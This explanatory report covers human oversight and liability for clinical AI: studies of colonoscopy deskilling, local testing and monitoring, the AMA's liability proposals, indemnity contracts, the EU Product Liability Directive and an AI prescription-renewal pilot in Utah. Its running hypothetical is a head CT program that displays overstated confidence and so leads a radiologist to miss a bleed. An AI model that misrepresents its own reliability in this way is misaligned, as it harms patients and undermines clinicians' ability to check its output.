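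None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from August 2, 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. In the Act as adopted, Annex III included triage of emergency patients and Annex I included the law on medical devices. Under that classification, the later date would apply to the head CT program.

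Regulators may struggle to tell whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that the requirement is hard to check with traditional compliance tests. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button and that the hospital has trained its staff, but would need something closer to an experiment to find out whether the staff notice errors. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one commentator's complaint that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying once a person is involved.

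### Do doctors keep the skills they need to check?

A competent doctor whom a hospital chooses to oversee an AI may lose skill by using it. The best-known evidence for this effect, called deskilling, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

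Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025; summarised by Zhou in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the centres performed some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

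Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), so the study does not show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, but these were too rare for a reliable comparison.

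The study had no control group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed over those months. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. The two groups of patients differed, but not always in a way that would explain the result. For example, the share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas.

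In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may practise spotting them less and concentrate on other tasks, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel lining. They argue that this shift is harmful only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. But a doctor who oversees an AI needs those skills whenever it is wrong, and usually has no warning that it is.

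Budzyń and two co-authors told van de Sande and colleagues and other critics that their study raised a hypothesis but did not settle it. They also suggested that deskilling may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in earlier trials. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. If using AI had lowered those doctors' detection rate without it by 6 percentage points, three-quarters of the 8-point benefit would disappear. Zhou points out that finding out would require checking whether the doctors who worked without AI in each trial had been using it at other times.

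A larger study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting drop in how often doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
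|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. But the result for experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have come to depend on it.

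Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. It could still affect doctors at a hospital that uses AI every day, because they are in the same position as the Polish doctors.

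Other evidence on deskilling is also mixed. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors maintained their unaided detection rates after AI was introduced, although they may also have been improving with practice. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), which defends that study, concedes that deskilling studies have varied too much in methods and populations for firm conclusions. A later review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy*, also calls the findings inconsistent.

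Loss of skill is therefore a plausible but unproven risk. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured the skill that matters most for oversight, which is finding polyps the AI misses while it is running. A doctor could do well with the AI off and still stop searching properly when it is on. One study that Zhou cites found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen with AI, which suggests they may have searched less widely.

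### What hospitals can do

Hospitals can test a program on their own patients before relying on it. Stanford, Zhou's hospital, tried a colonoscopy AI for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of colonoscopies with the AI and 41.8% without it, so the unit stopped using it. A hospital that had relied on the average result of the 44 trials would have expected a clear improvement.

A short local trial can mislead when the condition is rare. If a hospital runs the head CT program on 1,000 patients, only about 20 will have a bleed. Suppose the program finds 18 of them. Its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. To estimate it to within about 5 percentage points, the hospital needs around 140 bleeds, or 7,000 patients. It can reach that number much faster by running the program on old scans from patients whose diagnosis it already knows, provided its scanners and patients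 have not changed much since.

Monitoring has to continue after the program goes into use, because equipment, patients and software all change. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately. If a hospital tracks only the combined result, detection could hold steady while its doctors' own skills decline, and the hospital might not discover the problem until the system fails.

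Hospitals also need a way for staff to report AI errors, including those a doctor caught in time. These near misses never reach a court, but they are the best evidence of what the checks are catching. Staff can report only the errors they notice, so a low number of reports may mean that the program makes few errors or that nobody is checking for them. To find errors that staff missed, hospitals can compare the program's negative findings with later diagnoses, for instance by looking for patients who went home after a clear scan and came back with a bleed. Hospitals should also count how often doctors used the program, since ten errors in 100 scans and ten in 10,000 call for different responses.

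To preserve doctors' skills, van de Sande and colleagues propose periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. Another letter about the Polish study recommends similar sessions for trainees, who might otherwise never learn to search for polyps themselves. If the AI works as well as it did on average in the 44 trials, switching it off for 100 colonoscopies on real patients would mean finding adenomas in about eight fewer of them. Simulations with recorded examinations avoid that risk to patients and can include polyps that the AI is known to miss.

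## Shared liability: what developers, hospitals and insurers could bear

A hospital has less reason to pay for testing and monitoring if somebody else pays for the errors they would have caught. A common proposal is to put liability on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it. Legal economists call this party the cheapest cost avoider, a term from Guido Calabresi's 1970 book on accidents. The AMA has long supported the idea for medical AI. An earlier version of its policy, printed in Nashville Medical News, would place liability on the person or organisation "best positioned to know the AI system risks" and to avert harm.

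### One missed bleed with three causes

Suppose the head CT program displays "no bleed, 99% confidence" on scans where it is right only 90% of the time. A hospital requires its radiologists to use the program but has never tested it on local patients. One radiologist reads the message, glances at the scan and signs the report, missing a bleed large enough that any careful reader would see it. The patient suffers brain damage.

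| | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The 99% figure was wrong | Correct it for every customer |
| Hospital | How often the program erred on its own patients | Test it on old scans, then warn the radiologists or stop requiring it |
| Radiologist | This scan showed a bleed | Look at it properly |

Each of the three was best placed to prevent a different failure, so the principle does not single out any one of them. It does suggest that the developer should fix the confidence figure. Suppose 100 hospitals use the program, and the false figure leads to 20 serious injuries a year at an average cost of $500,000, or $10 million in total. The developer could correct the figure for $1 million, while the hospitals would spend $5 million if each had to discover the problem for itself at a cost of $50,000.

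The developer saves money by correcting the figure if it expects to pay more than a tenth of the $10 million loss, so it can have a reason to act even if others share the loss. But sharing it can leave another party with too little incentive. Suppose errors that only local testing can find cost each hospital's patients another $100,000 a year. A hospital that expects to pay a third of that will not spend $50,000 on a test. Negligence law partly solves this, because a party that took reasonable care pays nothing. If the developer and the radiologists have been careful, a careless hospital is liable for the full $100,000.

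### What the American Medical Association wants

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, October 29, 2026) describes a new AMA framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The AMA presents it as a call for "clear accountability to protect patients". *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the argument that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they do not control much of how AI is developed and deployed.

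The AMA went further two weeks later. According to Bettelheim, it called for state and federal laws that would:

- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- hold hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product
- make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance
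- make them disclose their products' limitations and performance data

The AMA speaks for physicians, and these proposals would reduce what physicians pay. In comments on the White House's AI plans, the AMA supports limiting "physician liability for AI errors and performance issues". Other medical bodies disagree. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, would make the physician solely liable. He also complained that under federal rules "solely the clinician" is liable when an algorithm discriminates against a patient. That overstates the problem. According to the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024), the rule requires hospitals and health systems, as well as physicians, to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce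 such discrimination. But the rule does leave out most developers, and it is fair to object to that on the best-placed-party principle.

The case for protecting physicians is strong when they could not have found the error. In one of the AMA's examples, an AI system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to verify the inputs. A malpractice claim against that physician would not help prevent the next error.

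The case is weaker for the radiologist who missed an obvious bleed, and protection depends largely on what "as intended" means. If the developer's instructions tell radiologists to read every scan independently, this one did not use the program as intended and gets no protection. Developers write those instructions, so they could remove almost all of the protection by telling doctors to verify everything. If "as intended" only means using the program on the right kind of patient, the radiologist is protected and has less reason to look carefully.

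Broader protection would also favour doctors who agree with the AI. A doctor who followed wrong advice could blame the product, but one who overruled correct advice could not, because the product worked. Mock jurors already judge radiologists more harshly for overruling a correct flag. A law that protected only doctors who follow the AI would add to that pressure and so increase over-reliance. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting any doctor who reasonably checked the advice, whether or not they then followed it.

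The proposal on required tools has a similar weakness. The version in Nashville Medical News holds that whoever requires the use of AI "must be assigned all applicable liability". Applied literally to the missed bleed, this would make the hospital pay for everything, including the developer's false figure and the radiologist's carelessness. A hospital could avoid this liability by "strongly recommending" the program instead, even if its doctors felt they had no choice. Even if a required tool prevented many more injuries than it caused, the hospital would have to pay for all the injuries it caused. A narrower rule would hold the hospital liable for what it controls: choosing the program, testing it, and giving radiologists enough time to disagree with it.

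### Contracts that pass the cost along

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. To get the head CT program, a hospital may have to agree to pay any claim against the developer that arises from the program's use. A doctor-owned practice that signs such a contract takes on the developer's risk directly. Bruce reports that the AMA's October framework targets these indemnity clauses.

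Suppose a jury awards the injured patient $1 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hospital and 30% to the radiologist. The developer would normally pay $400,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital reimburses that amount and ends up paying $700,000, while the developer pays nothing. The developer could have prevented the problem most cheaply, but under the indemnity its only reason to do so is its reputation.

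Such a contract can still be fair. The hospital decides how to use the program, and may accept the risk in return for a lower price. A small developer might be unable to sell at all if one lawsuit could bankrupt it. But a hospital can price the risk only if it knows how often the program is wrong and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Developers seldom publish these calibration results. Patients and employed doctors usually have no part in the negotiation.

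*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the industry group Coalition for Health AI, describing a "standoff" between health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models. They disagree over who will control AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and who will be held responsible for what they do. Hospitals fear, for instance, that an agent could act outside the hospital's protected systems and expose patients' records.

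### Objections from hospitals, device makers and patients

Hospitals have reason to worry about paying for other people's mistakes. Brian Anderson says that in most US states the healthcare provider is the liable party when an AI tool harms a patient. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. Hilbert was talking about AI in general, and courts have decided very few medical cases, so his account is a poor guide to what a hospital can expect.

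According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because hospitals have difficulty identifying flaws in opaque systems. This is reasonable for flaws in the model itself, but a hospital can count a program's errors without understanding how it works. Neither the hospital nor the developer can monitor the system well alone, because the developer would need to know which patients turned out to have a bleed, and only the hospital can easily find that out.

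AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Heavy monitoring of a harmless product would waste money, but monitoring is how a company learns the actual risk of a program whose accuracy may change from one hospital to the next.

FDA review also affects whether patients can sue. David Simon, a law professor, told Medical Economics (2025) that whether the agency regulates a tool as a device and how the tool reached the market will matter. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that patients largely cannot bring state-law claims about the safety of devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market by an easier route that gives their developers much less protection. Software that falls under the exemption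 for some clinical decision support has had no FDA review, so its developer cannot rely on that ruling.

Patients could lose most from a badly designed reform. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to find out how an AI product works, propose a reasonable alternative design and prove that the product caused the harm. Possible defendants may also blame one another, and their contracts may shift liability between them. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who worked on the same report as Cohen, was more optimistic that courts can resolve these questions.

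In some US states each defendant pays only its own share, so if a new law protects the radiologist and nobody else takes on that 30%, the patient gets $700,000 of the $1 million award. If the patient also cannot prove that the program was defective, only the hospital's $300,000 is left. The patient could lose that too if the hospital is liable only for the radiologist's negligence. An indemnity between the hospital and the developer does not by itself stop a patient from suing either of them. But a contract that leaves every medical decision to the doctor can help a developer argue that it owed the patient no duty of care, as HeartWise did in Alabama.

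A law that protects doctors from liability should therefore specify who compensates patients instead. One option is a public fund like New Zealand's, which compensates people injured by medical treatment regardless of fault. It would spare patients a dispute over whether the developer, hospital or doctor was responsible, but would do little to encourage careful design or checking unless it charged more to those whose products or practices caused more injuries.

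### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union has made it easier to sue developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The 1985 law it replaces did not clearly cover software, but the new directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based programs. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026. A hospital that develops a program for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

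Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after its release. No head CT program finds every bleed, so a single miss will not prove a defect. If a program is right 90% of the time, displaying 90% confidence gives the radiologist an accurate idea of what to expect. If it displays 99% instead, the radiologist may skip a check that was needed, and a patient could argue that the overstated confidence makes the program defective. Under the directive's preamble, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. American law's learned intermediary rule is more favorable to manufacturers that warn the doctor.

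The patient must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but two changes help. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

1. The manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence.
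2. The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the program was as accurate as the manufacturer claimed.

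A developer that never measured its program's calibration has no results to disclose, so the first presumption may not apply. The second could still apply if safety rules require that measurement. EU medical device law already requires clinical evidence, but the AI Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems have been postponed, as have its oversight duties.

The directive also prevents a developer from using the doctor's mistake to reduce what it owes the patient. If a defective program and a careless radiologist both contributed to the missed bleed, the patient can claim the full loss from the developer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. A contract cannot limit the developer's liability to the patient either. However, the directive does not generally stop a hospital from agreeing to reimburse the developer, so hospitals still need to check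 their contracts for such a term.

It is harder to say whether a developer is liable for wrong advice from an LLM. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old law, the EU's highest court held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The advice had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. An LLM is software, so it is a product, but a developer might argue that a wrong answer is only information. A system meant to give medical answers should probably be considered unsafe if it gives dangerous ones, but courts have yet to settle this.

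The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to have in place by December 9. If a country is late, a patient there generally cannot rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. National courts will decide how much evidence makes a claim plausible. Software already on the market stays under the old rules, but an update that substantially changes it may bring it under the new ones.

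The directive does not cover claims that a hospital or doctor was negligent. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people prove that somebody's fault in developing or using AI caused their injury. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European patient with the missed bleed will therefore have new help in suing the developer, but will face ordinary national rules when suing the hospital that never tested the program or the radiologist who barely looked.

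### Prescription renewals without a doctor in Utah

Doctronic, a US company that offers AI medical consultations, is testing prescription renewals by AI in Utah. When the pilot began in January 2026, it covered about 190 common medicines and excluded painkillers and ADHD drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system would handle that class alone.

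Reviewing 250 renewals can catch a common error but not a rare one. If the doctors find no serious mistakes in 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000 renewals. A renewal is usually less risky than a new prescription because the patient has already taken the drug. It can still harm the patient if, for example, their kidneys have deteriorated and the old dose is no longer safe.

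Because no doctor signs each renewal, the best-placed-party principle would make Doctronic liable, since it designs the questions, sees the answers and can change the software. The AMA's earlier policy would do the same, as it holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI "must accept this liability". The AMA is also wary of the pilot. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) quotes a Utah newspaper article by the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, that called for rigorous evaluation and "meaningful oversight" of such systems.

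Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, and Brian Anderson told Tanner that Utah was considering shared liability. Anderson thinks the insurance "might be a signal" that more technology companies will accept some liability, particularly for semi-autonomous uses. One insured company with a narrow service is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows that an insurer was willing to cover this kind of risk.

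Shared liability makes sense in Utah only for parties that control part of the risk. A clinic that sends the system an outdated list of medicines could reasonably pay for the resulting harm. Making a doctor pay would be much harder to justify if they wrote the original prescription a year earlier and never saw the renewal.

Insurance makes it more likely that injured patients get paid, since a young company may not have the money to compensate them. But a policy large enough for a doctor may be far too small for software. A doctor's mistake usually harms one patient, whereas a fault in the renewal system could affect everyone taking a particular drug before anyone notices. If AI alone outperforms doctors, as some predict it will, more services will resemble Doctronic's, and the size of these policies will matter more.

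### Incentives to calibrate, disclose and check

These schemes would reward different kinds of care.

| Scheme | Calibrating the model | Disclosing error rates | Checking the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the doctor is liable | Little reward for the developer | The developer may disclose them to protect itself | Strong incentive, but wasted if the doctor cannot find the error |
| The hospital indemnifies the developer | Little reward unless buyers demand it | Depends on what the hospital asks for before signing | Doctors' own liability is unchanged |
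| The AMA's November policy | More reward, because patients would sue the developer | Required by law | Weaker if it protects doctors who did not check |
| The EU directive | More reward, because a false figure may count as a defect | Courts can order it after an injury | National negligence law still applies |
| An insured autonomous service | Strong reward if premiums depend on error rates | The insurer may see them, but the public may not | No doctor checks each decision |

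Making developers pay for missed bleeds could also lead them to build programs that raise too many false flags. Suppose the developer of the head CT program lowers the program's threshold for flagging a scan. Sensitivity rises from 90% to 95%, and specificity falls from 95% to 80%. In 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a bleed, the program finds one more bleed and raises 147 more false flags. If a missed bleed is 20 times as bad as a needless second look, the change does about seven times as much harm as good. The developer still benefits, because patients sue over missed bleeds and hardly ever over false flags. A similar incentive could lead an LLM's developer to add so many warnings that doctors stop reading them.

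Regulators could counter this by requiring developers to publish how often the program is right at each level of confidence, for both positive and negative findings. This would make inflated risks as visible as understated ones. Hospitals would also need the freedom to report what they find. Some software contracts forbid customers from discussing a product's faults, and the AMA has opposed such "gag clauses" in medical AI since 2019.

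Insurers may be able to act sooner than courts. They have so far seen too few claims involving AI to base premiums on past payouts, but they could base them on measured errors. Before agreeing to cover a program, an insurer could ask the developer for calibration results and the hospital for a test on its own patients, then charge less if the results were good. A developer or hospital that had never measured the program's errors would pay more, which would remove some of the advantage of not knowing about them.
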